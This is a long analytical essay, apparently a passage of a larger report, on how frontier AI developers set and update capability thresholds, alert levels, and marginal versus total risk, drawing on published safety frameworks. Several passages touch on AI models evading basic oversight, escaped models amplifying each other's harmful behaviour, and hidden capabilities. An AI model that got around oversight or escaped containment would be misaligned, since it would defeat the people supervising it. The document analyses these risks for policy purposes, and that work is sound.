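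Retries can also make a large difference. With three independent tries at each step, a 50% chance of success becomes 87.5%, and the chance of finishing all five steps rises from 3.1% to 51%. Three tries at the whole task would raise it only to 9%. But to retry a single step, a person has to notice that it failed. This is easier in programming, where an error message may appear at once, than in a laboratory, where a mistake may not show for days.

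Repeated tries are not independent in practice either. Nguyen and Fithian looked at sets of runs in which the same AI model attempted the same task several times. If runs were independent and the length of a task captured its difficulty, all the runs would have had the same result in about 60% of the sets. They did in 83%. This may be partly because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, so a given model nearly always solves some and nearly always fails others. Whatever the reason, after one failure the next try is less likely to succeed than the model's average success rate suggests.

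An error can also do harm without ending the attempt. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words with a number for each and asked them to keep a running total as words came up, a task that requires no planning or outside knowledge. Nearly all the models were almost perfect on the first turn. But the best model tested this way, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing fifteen turns without a mistake. A constant accuracy of 99% per turn would have given it an 86% chance.

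To find out why, the researchers changed the record of earlier answers that the models could see. The more mistakes they inserted, the worse the models did at the hundredth turn. Larger models had the same weakness, but models that reason before answering did not. GPT-5 could carry out more than 2,100 steps in one go. A formula that assumes constant accuracy per step is therefore much too optimistic for some models, but may be reasonable for others.

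Models can also notice mistakes and repair them. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's original study of time horizons, researchers read records of failed attempts and judged newer models markedly better at adapting after an error. If a novice with a 50% chance of success at each step of a five-step task repaired half of the failures, the chance would rise to 75% per step and 24% for the whole task.

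### Does the risk of failure change during a task?

Researchers have argued over how these effects balance out in METR's data. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that a model has a constant risk of failing for every minute the task would take a person. If so, doubling a task's length squares the chance of success, so a model that completes half of one-day tasks would complete a quarter of two-day tasks. The tasks it could complete 80% of the time would be about a third as long as those it could complete half the time. METR measured a larger gap, with the 80% tasks only a quarter to a sixth as long.

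In February 2026, Ord withdrew the proposal. Gus Hamilton had since fitted a more flexible curve to the data, and for every model the risk of failure seemed to decline as a task went on. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord concluded that models do better on long tasks than a constant risk would suggest, and worse on short ones.

In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) replied that the curve can't show this, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks would produce the same shape. For example, suppose half of the tasks carry a 10% risk of failure in every hour and the other half carry a 90% risk. In the first hour, 50% of attempts fail. Nine in ten of the remaining attempts are on easy tasks, so the overall failure rate in the second hour is only 18%. The risk appears to fall, although it never changed within any task.

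Zhao used repeated runs of the same task to separate the two explanations and found no evidence of a declining risk. For five of the strongest models in METR's earlier data, the results suggested a rising risk, as expected if errors build up. That finding depends on assumptions that can't be confirmed from the data, and it disappeared in the newer data when Zhao used only tasks that people had been timed on. The evidence for a rising risk is weaker than the argument that a curve alone can't settle the question.

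The dispute matters because evaluators often want to extend results to tasks longer or more demanding than any they have tested. Ord notes that two curves fit METR's data about equally well, but their estimates of the longest task a model can complete 99% of the time differ by a factor of 20.

### Measuring combined effects

Risk models can include these connections, but Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) found in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* that published work on quantifying AI risk tends to overlook how the probabilities of different events depend on each other. They recommend several methods from other industries, including *Bayesian networks*, which Jackson and colleagues also propose for cyberattacks. In a Bayesian network, the probability of each event depends on the events and conditions leading to it. The example with two groups of novices is a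 very small Bayesian network in which skill affects all five steps. A realistic network needs numbers for every such connection, and experts have to guess the ones nobody has measured.

A trial could measure some combined effects by dividing people into four groups that have the model, the tool, both or neither. The combined effect is the gain from having both minus the sum of the two separate gains. Neither the Active Site trial nor the one by Zhang and colleagues used this design. One obstacle is that detecting a combined effect as large as the gain in an ordinary two-group trial would require about four times as many participants in total.

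## When does a large gain matter although the level is below the threshold?

A model that raises a novice's chance of success from 2% to 6% is still well below a 20% threshold. If the developer's rules depend only on the threshold, the developer doesn't have to act. But the gain may still matter. A later model could cross the threshold before anyone tests again, harm can grow while the level stays below the threshold, and most of the model's help may go to people the threshold doesn't describe.

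### Crossing between two tests

If the threshold is a 20% chance of success, and the best model's chance is now 5% and doubles every four months, it will reach the threshold in eight months. A developer that tests every six months will measure 5% at the start, 14% at month 6 and 40% at month 12. The first two results look safe, but by the third, capability has been above the threshold for four months and has doubled in that time.

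To avoid this, the developer can set an *alert level* below the threshold, and start testing more closely or preparing safeguards when a model reaches it. The alert level has to be low enough that a model just below it can't cross the threshold before the next test. In six months, capability grows by a factor of 2^(6/4), or 2.83, so the alert level is 1 / 2.83, or 0.35, of the threshold. If safeguards take three more months to build, the developer needs nine months' warning, and the alert level falls to 1 / 2^(9/4), or 0.21, of the threshold.

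In the example, the first reading is 0.25. With an alert level of 0.35, this reading doesn't trigger an alert, so the developer starts work on the safeguards at month 6 and finishes at month 9, a month too late. With an alert level of 0.21, the developer starts at once and finishes at month 3, five months early.

In general:

alert level = 2^(−(months between tests + months to prepare safeguards) / doubling time in months)

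| Doubling time | Tests every 3 months | Tests every 6 months | Tests every 6 months, safeguards take 3 more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| 4 months | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.21 |
| 7 months | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.41 |

The level shows only how far away the threshold is, so the developer has to estimate the doubling time from the gain over an earlier model. If the previous model scored 3% four months ago and the new one scores 6%, the doubling time is four months and a threshold of 20% is about seven months away. If the previous model scored 5% instead, the doubling time is about 15 months and the threshold is more than two years away. Two scores from small trials make this estimate unreliable, so a developer would want a longer series. A gain over a search engine can't be used for the estimate because it doesn't show how much of the improvement is recent.

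Real models arrive one at a time, so capability rises in jumps. Testing every new model before release would keep any model above the threshold from reaching the public untested, which removes much of the danger but not all of it. If the safeguards aren't ready, the developer has to delay the release or go ahead without them. OpenAI had this problem even before release, when it paused some internal work on GPT-6 Astra for security reasons, weeks before it rated the model Critical. Thieves can also steal a model before testing is finished, and new techniques can improve a model after its release.

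### What developers' rules do about a gain

The two triggers for retesting in Anthropic's 2025 policy, a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of improvements in technique, amount to similar periods of time. A footnote to Anthropic's current policy gives an example of a year of progress in which computing power and efficiency each triple, for a ninefold increase in total. At that pace, a fourfold increase takes about seven and a half months.

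The 2025 policy also required Anthropic to forecast, informally, how much the results would improve through further training and better techniques before the next round of tests. The company had to allow for techniques that a moderately resourced group could apply to a stolen model. If a model was just below a threshold, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer could limit further training to less than a fourfold increase until the stricter safeguards were in place. This worked like an alert level, except that it had no set number and the officer did not have to act.

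The original 2023 policy was stricter on paper. It required tests every three months and a sixfold buffer, meaning that a model that passed should have stayed below the threshold even with six times as much scaling. Anthropic dropped both requirements in October 2024. The short interval had led teams to prioritize frequent tests over good ones, and Anthropic admitted that its techniques could not predict a buffer with confidence. It considered the risk minimal as long as capabilities improved fairly smoothly with scale, but said that numerical predictions might become necessary later.

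Anthropic replaced the compute trigger when it rewrote the policy in 2026. It now publishes a Risk Report on all its public models every three to six months. Between reports, it must publish an analysis whenever it releases a model that it judges "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has analysed in public. For models that only its own staff use, a similar rule gives it 30 days to publish, but covers only the risks from misaligned AI systems and automated research. A capability gain can still trigger an analysis, but Anthropic decides which gains are significant. An auditor with access to the company's records could have checked whether effective compute had increased fourfold, but would find it much harder to check whether a model is "significantly" more capable.

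Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) comes closest to the calculation above. The company sets "alert thresholds" below its capability thresholds, which it calls Critical Capability Levels, to warn that a model may reach a critical level before the next full assessment. If progress speeds up, the company may test more often or adjust the alert thresholds. The framework gives no figures for the alert thresholds.

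Google DeepMind may also move an alert threshold after a model has reached it, if a closer look shows that the model is still far from the critical level and its risks are acceptable. That is reasonable if the first threshold was too cautious. But a developer that raised the threshold every time a model reached it would soon have no warning before the critical level.

Google DeepMind first checks later versions of a model for new capabilities or a material increase in performance, partly with general benchmarks. It repeats the full assessment only if it finds such a gain and thinks the gain could undermine its earlier case that the risks are acceptable. This saves work, but a version that improved mainly at something dangerous might not stand out on general benchmarks.

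### From 16 steps to a finished attack

There can be little warning before a new model completes an attack that earlier models could not. Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, never finished the UK AI Security Institute's 32-step network attack, but in April Claude Mythos Preview finished it in 3 of 10 attempts.

The institute didn't set a threshold, but suppose a developer had set one at finishing the attack in a fifth of attempts. Opus 4.6 would have scored zero, which gives no warning, because zero doubled is still zero. The average number of steps would have been more useful. Opus 4.6 averaged 16, half of the attack, which put it above both alert levels calculated earlier. We can't conclude that it was one doubling away from finishing, since the remaining steps may have been harder. But a developer tracking the number of steps would have had a reason to start preparing in February.

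Ten attempts are also too few to tell whether a model is above or below such a threshold. After 3 successes in 10, the 95% interval for the true success rate runs from about 7% to 65%. Even a model that fails all ten attempts could have a true rate as high as 31%.

A model that completes only half an attack may also help an attacker. A person with some skill could take over where the model got stuck, and the model would have saved them the first 16 steps. A test that counts only attacks the model finishes by itself doesn't measure this help.

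### Harm below the threshold

A threshold is a chosen point on a continuous scale. If a hundred people make the attempt, raising their success rate from 2% to 6% produces four more successes, and so does raising it from 18% to 22%. Only the second increase crosses a threshold at 20% and triggers stronger safeguards, although the added harm is the same.

This argument assumes that the number of attempts stays constant, but more people may try when the chances are better. Suppose a hundred people try when the success rate is 2%, and attempts rise in proportion to the rate. A rise from 2% to 6% then increases successes from 2 to 18, and a rise from 18% to 22% increases them from 162 to 242. The second rise adds five times as many successes as the first, so it makes sense to save the most expensive safeguards for the higher level. But the first rise still makes successful attacks nine times as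 common, which is hard to ignore just because the level is low.

In April 2026, Google DeepMind introduced a lower tier of thresholds called Tracked Capability Levels. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) explain that the new levels should help the company find less extreme risks sooner, in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, an announcement updated for the change. There are two so far. A model reaches the first if it helps people with low to medium resources enough to create a material risk of chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks that cause significant but not severe harm. The second concerns a model's ability to understand its own situation and get around basic oversight. A model reaches it if Google DeepMind can't rule out that the model would significantly undermine human control without further safeguards.

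Unlike an alert threshold, which matters because a more dangerous level may be close, a Tracked Capability Level matters even if models never improve again. Once a model reaches one, Google DeepMind assesses the remaining risk and applies safeguards in proportion to it. It requires a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable, only at the critical levels.

*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a post by a member of GovAI, welcomes the new tier but criticises its wording. For weapons, the tracked level and the critical level differ only in the words "significant" and "severe", and the framework doesn't explain the boundary between them. The criticism seems right, because an outsider can't tell which level a model has reached without a number of deaths or an amount of damage to separate the two.

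Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) also has two tiers. Yellow lines are early-warning indicators, and a model that crosses one needs stronger safeguards and a controlled release. Red lines are intolerable thresholds, and development or release of a model that crosses one should be suspended. The laboratory evaluated 18 models available by July 2025. None crossed a red line, or the yellow line for cyberattacks or uncontrolled AI research. Most crossed the yellow line for persuasion, and the laboratory couldn't rule out that most also crossed it for biology and chemistry. These results are out of date, since all of the models are now more than a year old.

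The laboratory derives its red lines from unacceptable outcomes and its yellow lines from threat scenarios that could contribute to those outcomes, so a yellow line isn't a fixed fraction of the red one. Crossing a yellow line therefore calls for action, but a developer can't infer from it how many months remain before a model crosses the red line.

### Who gets the help?

Most thresholds apply to a particular kind of user. Suppose a developer sets a threshold at a 20% chance of success for novices, and a new model raises their chance from 2% to 4%. The same model raises an expert team's chance from 20% to 45%. If ten novices and two expert teams each try once, the model adds 0.2 expected successes among the novices and 0.5 among the teams. An evaluator who tested only novices would put the model at a fifth of the threshold and miss most of the added harm.

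Anthropic's two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons do not clearly cover a model that only speeds up the work of a team that already has a leading specialist. The first, *CB-1*, covers models that help people with basic technical backgrounds obtain known weapons. The second, *CB-2*, covers models that could replace a world-leading specialist in a well-resourced team developing new weapons. For CB-2, Anthropic has in mind weapons that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19, specialists of whom there are perhaps hundreds, and a team with millions of dollars and support from recent doctoral graduates of top programmes.

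In June 2026, Anthropic released a new model in two forms. Claude Fable 5 is for general use and has extra safeguards, while Claude Mythos 5 has some of them lifted and is only for vetted partners. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Anthropic treats the model as CB-1, as it did several earlier models. It judges that the model falls short of CB-2, but describes this judgement as much less clear than for previous models.

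The strongest evidence for CB-2 came from a harmless planning exercise. Six teams had 16 hours to work out how to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Each team had a PhD biologist, an expert in using AI models, and access to Mythos 5. Three of the biologists specialized in plant disease. Two of the three teams without a specialist beat all three teams with one. Expert graders estimated that the work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

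Anthropic takes the result as a sign that the model cancelled out the specialists' advantage. It may have, but six teams are too few to tell. If all six had been equally good, the non-specialist teams would have done at least this well one time in five by luck. They could also have done this well if the specialists still had a modest advantage. Every team had the model, so there was no control group, and the estimate of 40 to 95 days is the graders' judgement.

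Some of the quick tests showed no gain. On the Virology Capabilities Test, Mythos 5 scored 56% and Mythos Preview 57%, and on one of two longer virology tasks Mythos 5 did slightly worse than its predecessor. Anthropic attributes the lower score on the longer task to shorter answers that skipped details the graders rewarded, not to a loss of capability. A developer that relied on these tests would have missed a gain that human experts noticed.

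Anthropic gives two main reasons for placing Mythos 5 below CB-2. First, the model rarely came up with approaches that reviewers considered new, and its designs tended to be too complicated. Second, it had poor strategic judgement. It made over-optimistic plans and sometimes carried out plans after noticing flaws in them. In a separate trial, five teams of three used the model to plan a catastrophic scenario. They reported moderate to high uplift at most steps, but every plan had critical gaps. Anthropic couldn't check any of the model's biological designs in a laboratory, and it expects models to do worse in real work than in tests.

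These are good reasons to doubt that the model can replace a leading specialist. They are much weaker reasons to doubt that it can help a team that already has one, because the specialist can supply the ideas and judgement that the model lacks. In the chemistry tests, users with more expertise benefited more from the model. Anthropic concludes that Mythos 5 can probably speed up expert teams working on new biological weapons and materially increase their chances of success.

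Anthropic's May 2025 policy had a threshold that would have covered such a team. It concerned substantial uplift to moderately resourced state programmes with expert teams, and one of its examples was "substantially accelerating existing processes". Under that wording, it would be hard to argue that Mythos 5 was clearly below the threshold. Anthropic later replaced that threshold, and revised the one for new weapons again on May 26, 2026, two weeks before it published the system card. It said the revision would better track the threat of concern. This history does not show that Anthropic changed the threshold to suit the model, but whether Mythos 5 is judged to be below it depends heavily on which actors the definition covers.

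Anthropic added safeguards in response to the gain, although it placed Mythos 5 below the CB-2 threshold. When a user of Fable 5 asks about advanced biology, new classifiers pass the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Vetted users with beneficial projects can get access to the full biological capabilities of Mythos 5. Anthropic still thought a determined and well-resourced state attacker could have a significant chance of reaching the unprotected model, for instance by stealing its weights. It rated the catastrophic risk from new weapons as low but higher than for any earlier model. In September, Anthropic also placed the successor, Mythos 5.1, below CB-2 "with some uncertainty", and kept the same biological safeguards for the public version of that model.

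### The case against reacting to every gain

If developers add safeguards whenever a model improves, what is the threshold for? Under Anthropic's policy, a model that reaches CB-2 should have protections that cover a wider range of uses, and Fable 5 already has them. For Anthropic's own plans, a CB-2 verdict would mainly have added work on detecting the most worrying threats early, to share with policymakers. Anthropic also recommends much stronger security against theft at that level, but doesn't commit to it unilaterally. It says that when it already has the necessary safeguards, it may analyse in less detail whether a model has crossed a threshold. This saves effort but gives outsiders less analysis to check.

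A warning is also less useful when it applies to nearly every model. Shanghai AI Lab, for example, places most of its 18 models in the yellow zone for persuasion, so the label is little help to a developer deciding which of them needs attention first.

Safeguards also burden ordinary users. The blogger thezvi complains in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that a "(sometimes comically) broad range" of biology questions sends users to the weaker model. Anthropic acknowledges that it put coverage ahead of precision to release Fable 5 sooner, and says it will improve the classifiers. Until then, some students and researchers with harmless questions will lose access to the better model.

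More frequent testing has a drawback too, because the tests may be rushed. With a doubling time of four months, testing every three months instead of every six raises the alert level from 0.35 to 0.59, which should mean fewer false alarms. But if rushed tests bring out only 60% of what a model can do, a model at 0.59 will score about 0.35. The developer then has to react at the same score as before, despite testing twice as often. Anthropic's experience with three-month testing suggests that this is a real risk.

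An alert level can also be much too cautious. Suppose a developer imposes restrictions at 0.21 of the threshold because it expects capability to double every four months. If capability instead doubles once a year, users will face those restrictions for 27 months before any model reaches the threshold.

These are strong objections to restricting a model after every gain, but not to tracking gains. A rise from 0.01 to 0.03 of the threshold and a rise from 0.12 to 0.36 are both threefold. If capability doubles every four months, the first leaves about 20 months before a model crosses the threshold, and the second leaves about six. The first gain needs little more than a note in the records, while the second justifies closer tests and work on safeguards, which most users would never notice. Restricting users requires a better reason, such as serious harm below the threshold or real doubt about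 whether the model has already crossed it. Anthropic had both reasons to restrict Fable 5, so that decision is easier to defend than the breadth of the restrictions.

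## When does a high level matter although the new model adds little?

Suppose one company has released a model that gives a novice a 24% chance of success, and anyone can get around its safeguards. A second company then finishes a model that raises the chance to 25%. Both models are above a threshold of 20%, so the second company's rules require strong safeguards. What would those safeguards achieve?

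### The case for looking at the margin

If a hundred novices make the attempt each year and all of them use the first model, 24 succeed. If the second company releases its model unprotected and everyone switches to it, 25 succeed. Perfect safeguards on the second model would prevent only one success a year, because novices could still use the first. Yet they would block the same harmless requests, use the same computing power and delay the release just as long as safeguards that prevented all 25. The company might do more good by spending its safeguards budget on outside defences, such as disease surveillance, which work against people using either model.

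The argument is strongest when the first model is free to download. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues argued that people should judge open models by how much risk they add to the risk from closed models and older tools such as search engines. The same reasoning applies to a closed model once an equally capable open one exists, because guarding the closed model's weights achieves little if a thief can download the open model instead. According to Williams and colleagues, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI appears to let companies make this comparison with open models when they decide on security measures, but it is less clear whether the code allows it for other safeguards.

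In its 2026 policy, Anthropic argues that a developer that pauses development to build safeguards while others continue may lose its ability to do safety research. If so, the pause could be harmful as well as ineffective.

This reasoning is sound, but it concerns only what one company can change and doesn't show that 24 successes a year are tolerable. The reasoning also depends on all hundred novices being able and willing to use the first model.

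### The conditions that companies attach

By the count of Williams and colleagues, at least six of the thirteen organisations with safety frameworks in October 2025 took competitors' models into account. OpenAI added a clause on this to its framework in April 2025. The clause applies if another developer releases a model with a High or Critical capability but without comparable safeguards. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, it may lower the safeguards it requires of itself, on three conditions:

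- OpenAI has to judge that the change "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm".
- It has to acknowledge the change publicly.
- It has to keep its safeguards "at a level more protective than the other AI developer", and share information to support that claim.

The last condition still allows OpenAI to weaken its safeguards a lot. If they stop 90% of attackers and the competitor's stop 20%, OpenAI could reduce its own to 21% and still be more protective. Preventing such a reduction therefore depends mainly on the limit on overall risk, and OpenAI doesn't define a meaningful increase. The duty to announce the change is more useful, because it gives outsiders a chance to object. However, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group also considers the risk from other companies' models when it first judges whether safeguards are sufficient, and the framework attaches none of these conditions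 to that judgement.

OpenAI has recently been stricter than the clause requires. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes the company as holding back models such as GPT-6.1 Astra when it needs more time to meet its own safety standards. OpenAI may not keep the clause when it rewrites its framework.

Williams and colleagues trace how Anthropic widened the conditions under which it might loosen its restrictions. In 2023, Anthropic said it might do so only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor being about to cause a global catastrophe, and only after consulting governments. From October 2024, it might also do so if a competitor was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards and this posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic reasoned that "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". In return, it promised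 to acknowledge the overall level of risk and to press the US government for regulation.

Such clauses are unusual outside AI. Williams and colleagues point out that it is hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to relax its safety measures because a competitor has killed more passengers. They find a partial parallel in biosecurity, where one more laboratory working with a virus may add relatively little risk if several already do. But those laboratories, unlike AI companies, work under strict oversight.

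### What a company would have to know

To use such a clause honestly, a company has to establish three things. Williams and colleagues explain how it could go wrong on each.

The company must show that the competitor's model has crossed the threshold. Anthropic couldn't say for certain whether its own Claude Opus 4 had crossed it, even though it knew far more about that model than about anyone else's. A competitor's published scores may come from different tests or be exaggerated. Joint testing would help, and OpenAI and Anthropic have already collaborated on evaluations.

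The company must also show that the competitor's safeguards are weaker. This is hard because developers keep some safeguards secret, and others aren't visible in a model's behaviour. Two companies can also get equally good protection from different methods. Williams and colleagues add that companies seem to lack rigorous ways to measure even their own safeguards.

Finally, the company must show that lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the total risk. To do this, it must decide how large an increase would be meaningful, and which safeguards it could lower and by how much.

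If a company is 80% sure of the first claim, 80% sure of the second given the first, and 80% sure of the third given the other two, it should be only 51% sure that the whole argument holds. Its errors are also likely to lean one way, because a company under commercial pressure has reasons to overrate its competitor's model and underrate its competitor's safeguards, and both mistakes make relaxing its own safeguards look more justified.

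For misuse, the last claim depends on attackers knowing about the competitor's model, being able to switch to it easily, and gaining nothing from using both. The table uses invented figures to show what happens if one of these conditions fails. As before, a novice has a 2% chance of success without either model, 24% with the competitor's unprotected model, and 25% with the new one. If the new model is unprotected, everyone can use it.

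| Situation among 100 attackers | Successes if the new model is protected | Successes if it is not | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three conditions hold | 24 | 25 | 1 |
| Only 40 know about the competitor's model | 10.8 | 25 | 14.2 |
| All know about it, but 30 can't run it | 17.4 | 25 | 7.6 |
| Using both models gives a 35% chance | 24 | 35 | 11 |

In every row, the new model on its own is only one percentage point better than the competitor's. But when a condition fails, the new model's safeguards prevent 7 to 15 times as many successes as you would expect from that one-point gain. You can't see this by comparing the two models in a laboratory, because the difference comes from what attackers know, what they can run and how they combine their tools.

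Williams and colleagues question the conditions that attackers know about the other model and can easily switch to it, although they accept that switching is probably easy in most cases. They also think that two models probably complement each other at least sometimes. A company could reasonably answer that determined attackers follow the news and would soon hear about a dangerous model that anyone can download. The argument for relaxing safeguards is therefore strongest when the other model is a famous open one that runs on ordinary hardware, and much weaker when it is a closed competitor whose safeguards only appear weak.

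### Risks that grow with every deployment

According to the argument about misuse, models are substitutes because an attacker needs only one that works, so a second adds little. But each model causes its own accidents. A second model that gives bad health advice adds to the total harm unless all its users would otherwise have used the first. Williams and colleagues expect the same of other accidental harms, such as models worsening a mental illness. They think it may also apply to harm from the way AI changes the institutions and markets that use it.

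The argument fits loss of control even less well, because a dangerous system might act without any attacker choosing to use it. If each of two models independently has a 1% chance of causing such an event, the chance that at least one does is 1.99%, almost double. A competitor's poor containment doesn't help contain the first company's model. Williams and colleagues add that several escaped models could make things worse by amplifying each other's harmful behaviour or exchanging code. That is speculative, but the calculation doesn't depend on it.

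A company could therefore have a fair case for relaxing its refusals of one kind of dangerous request, but not for weakening its protections against accidents or loss of control. OpenAI's clause partly reflects this distinction, since it allows a change only in the category of capability where the competitor has crossed the threshold. But one category can involve both kinds of risk. Under the same framework, a model with a High cyber capability needs safeguards against attackers and, if the company uses it widely internally, against the model itself.

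### The third developer

In an online argument about whether marginal risk is a useful idea, a critic estimated that each leading AI developer's marginal risk should be at least a tenth of the total, since there are only three to ten such developers. The critic argued that if the total risk is human extinction, a tenth of it is still unacceptable.

A commenter replied that the last developer's share can be much smaller than that. In the commenter's example, three developers each have an independent 80% chance of building an AI system that could kill everyone, and a 10% chance of making that system safe enough that it doesn't. The first developer to build such a system decides the outcome for everybody.

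| Number of developers | Chance that at least one builds the system | Chance of catastrophe | Added by the latest developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 80% | 72% | 72 points |
| Two | 96% | 86.4% | 14.4 points |
| Three | 99.2% | 89.28% | 2.88 points |

The third developer adds only 2.88 points to a total of 89.28%, about a thirtieth. The critic accepted that the simple estimate had been too naive, but also called the scenario terrible. The small margin is not reassuring, because it is small only as a result of two other developers having already made catastrophe very likely.

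Since the three are identical, each developer can count itself as the third and truthfully say that it adds 2.88 points. Their three claims sum to 8.64 points, which leaves more than 80 points of the risk unattributed. If one developer stopped, the risk would hardly change, but if all three stopped, it would disappear. The marginal figure therefore measures the effect of one company acting alone, and it is the wrong figure for a government or a group of companies deciding together.

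Courts have faced a similar problem. Williams and colleagues describe a worker exposed to asbestos at five mines, when exposure at any two would have caused the disease. Each mine's operator can argue that the worker would have fallen ill without exposure at that mine. Some legal systems hold every operator liable anyway. Williams and colleagues think AI companies could face similar claims, especially one that recognised a risk, protected against it and then weakened the protection.

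The calculation also leaves out the third developer's effect on the other two. If more competition makes everyone hurry, and the chance of a safe system falls from 10% to 7%, the total rises to 92.3% and the third developer adds 5.9 points, twice as much as before. But if the others don't hurry, the third developer has a 20% chance of making its system safe because it is more careful, and each developer is equally likely to be first, the total is 86.0%. That is slightly less than the 86.4% with two developers, so the third developer reduces the risk by joining the race.

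thezvi, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reprints a defence of Anthropic by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, that relies partly on an effect of this kind. Amodei argues that a company can raise safety standards across the industry by showing how to build AI responsibly, and has much more influence if its models are among the best. As an example of what this costs, he says Anthropic has kept its strict biological safeguards although competitors sometimes advertise their more permissive ones. That is real evidence against the fear that companies always sink to the weakest standard. It doesn't show that Anthropic's presence lowers the total risk, which also depends on how much faster the others move because of it. The two variations above start from the same scenario and reach opposite verdicts after small changes in numbers that nobody can measure, and a company is a poor judge of whether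 it is the careful one.

### Eight small steps

Small increases in risk can also compound over time. Suppose a developer's rule allows a release if it multiplies the previous model's risk by no more than 1.3. Eight releases in a row each multiply the risk by 1.25, so all of them pass. The risk is 1.56 times its starting level after two releases, 2.44 times after four, and 5.96 times (1.25⁸) after eight. If the chance of a catastrophe was 0.5% a year at the start, it is now about 3%.

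The Frontier Model Forum calls this risk creep. Williams and colleagues compare it to a frog that doesn't notice the water slowly heating. They distinguish risk creep from a race to the bottom, in which one company drops its safeguards and the others quickly follow. A race to the bottom is at least easy to see, and people may object while there is still time to reverse it.

A stricter limit on each release doesn't solve the problem, because the developer can take smaller steps. Sixteen releases that each multiply the risk by 1.118 produce the same sixfold increase, and each would pass a limit of 1.15. The online critic of marginal risk suggested that a limit on how fast risk may grow would make more sense. If the eight releases take two years, risk grows by a factor of 2.44 a year, which breaks a limit of 1.3 a year. But that limit would still allow a sixfold increase in about seven years.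 To stop the growth, a developer needs a fixed baseline or a limit on total risk. In this example, a limit of 2% a year on total risk would block the seventh release.

Adding more companies makes the creep harder to notice. If four companies release two models each, and compare each one with the best model already available, the risk still rises sixfold, even though no company has contributed more than a factor of 1.56.

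Each step is also very hard to measure. Suppose all of the added risk comes from novices succeeding more often, and their success rate rises from 4.2% to 25% over the eight releases. The last release raises it from 20% to 25%. By the earlier sample-size formula, detecting that step would take about 1,090 people in each arm, while detecting the whole rise would take only about 41. Evaluators who compare each model with the previous one could therefore find no significant difference eight times in a row and miss a change that a small trial against the original baseline would probably detect.

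Risk doesn't have to grow in this way. If better defences reduce the risk by a fifth between one release and the next, they cancel the 25% increase, because 1.25 × 0.8 = 1. People may also accept some additional risk in return for the models' benefits to medicine or science. But somebody has to check whether the defences are keeping up and whether the benefits are worth the risk, and a rule that compares each model only with the one before it gives nobody a reason to do so.

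### Reporting the total as well

Anthropic's 2026 policy partly addresses this problem. The old clause on competitors treated marginal risk as an exception to the company's promises. Anthropic has now built marginal risk into the policy itself by separating its own plans from its advice to the industry. In exchange, it must be more open about total risk. In its Risk Reports, it must assess the absolute risk that remains after safeguards for each kind of threat and explain why the benefits justify that risk.

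Anthropic may find that the industry-wide risk from systems like its own is high, and justify going ahead partly on the grounds that it contributes only a small share of that risk. If so, it must also use its report to compare its models and safeguards with its competitors', explain how the comparison affected the decision, describe the benefits of continuing, and list what it did to warn the public and promote regulation. If the small-share argument is a major reason for the decision, the report needs approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (an independent body that helps choose Anthropic's directors), as well as from the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer.

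These conditions are better than the old clause's because they make a convenient argument harder to use. But Anthropic defines a marginal argument as one that takes account of the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". The word "unavoidably" is questionable, because several companies acting together, or a government, may be able to avoid risks that Anthropic can't avoid alone.

The policy also includes promises to delay or add protections, mostly for models that could automate AI research. If Anthropic has such a model and a clear lead, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses the lead. If all its relevant competitors can make such an argument, it will match or exceed their protections, delaying if necessary. Neither promise covers a close race in which only some competitors are careful, which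 seems the most likely case. Anthropic says it would strongly consider a pause in other situations too, but doesn't commit to one. Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, criticises the company for abandoning its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop. Amodei defends the change as necessary for flexibility, according to thezvi's summary of the exchange.

The latest of these reports is Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) from August. Its section on misaligned models rests on eight main claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and that the expected harm from known misalignment is low. None of the eight compares Anthropic's models with another company's, so a reader can assess the argument without knowing about competitors. The rating for this threat rose from "very low" to "low". According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new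 alignment concerns* (2026), the report also revealed that Anthropic had an unreleased model more capable than Claude Mythos 5. A comparison of public products would have missed that model.

thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, welcomes the fact that the company covers both absolute and marginal risk. He notes that the Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an outside review of the report but did not, and thinks it should do so next time. GovAI sees the reports as a way for Anthropic to signal when it considers the risk from the whole industry too high.

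Outsiders have so far had limited means of checking the ratings. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which covers only that section, as relatively lightweight and based only on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review. They say that the company redacted nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions. They expect different terms in future. According to thezvi, METR questioned the report's methods but agreed that the risk is low.

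Ratings in words also can't be added up. If five companies each describe their own risk as low and each means 1% a year, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 4.9% a year if the risks are independent. If each means 0.01%, it is about 0.05%. A report on one company's absolute risk is clearly better than one that gives only its marginal risk, but it still doesn't show the industry's total risk.

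### When capability stands still and risk moves

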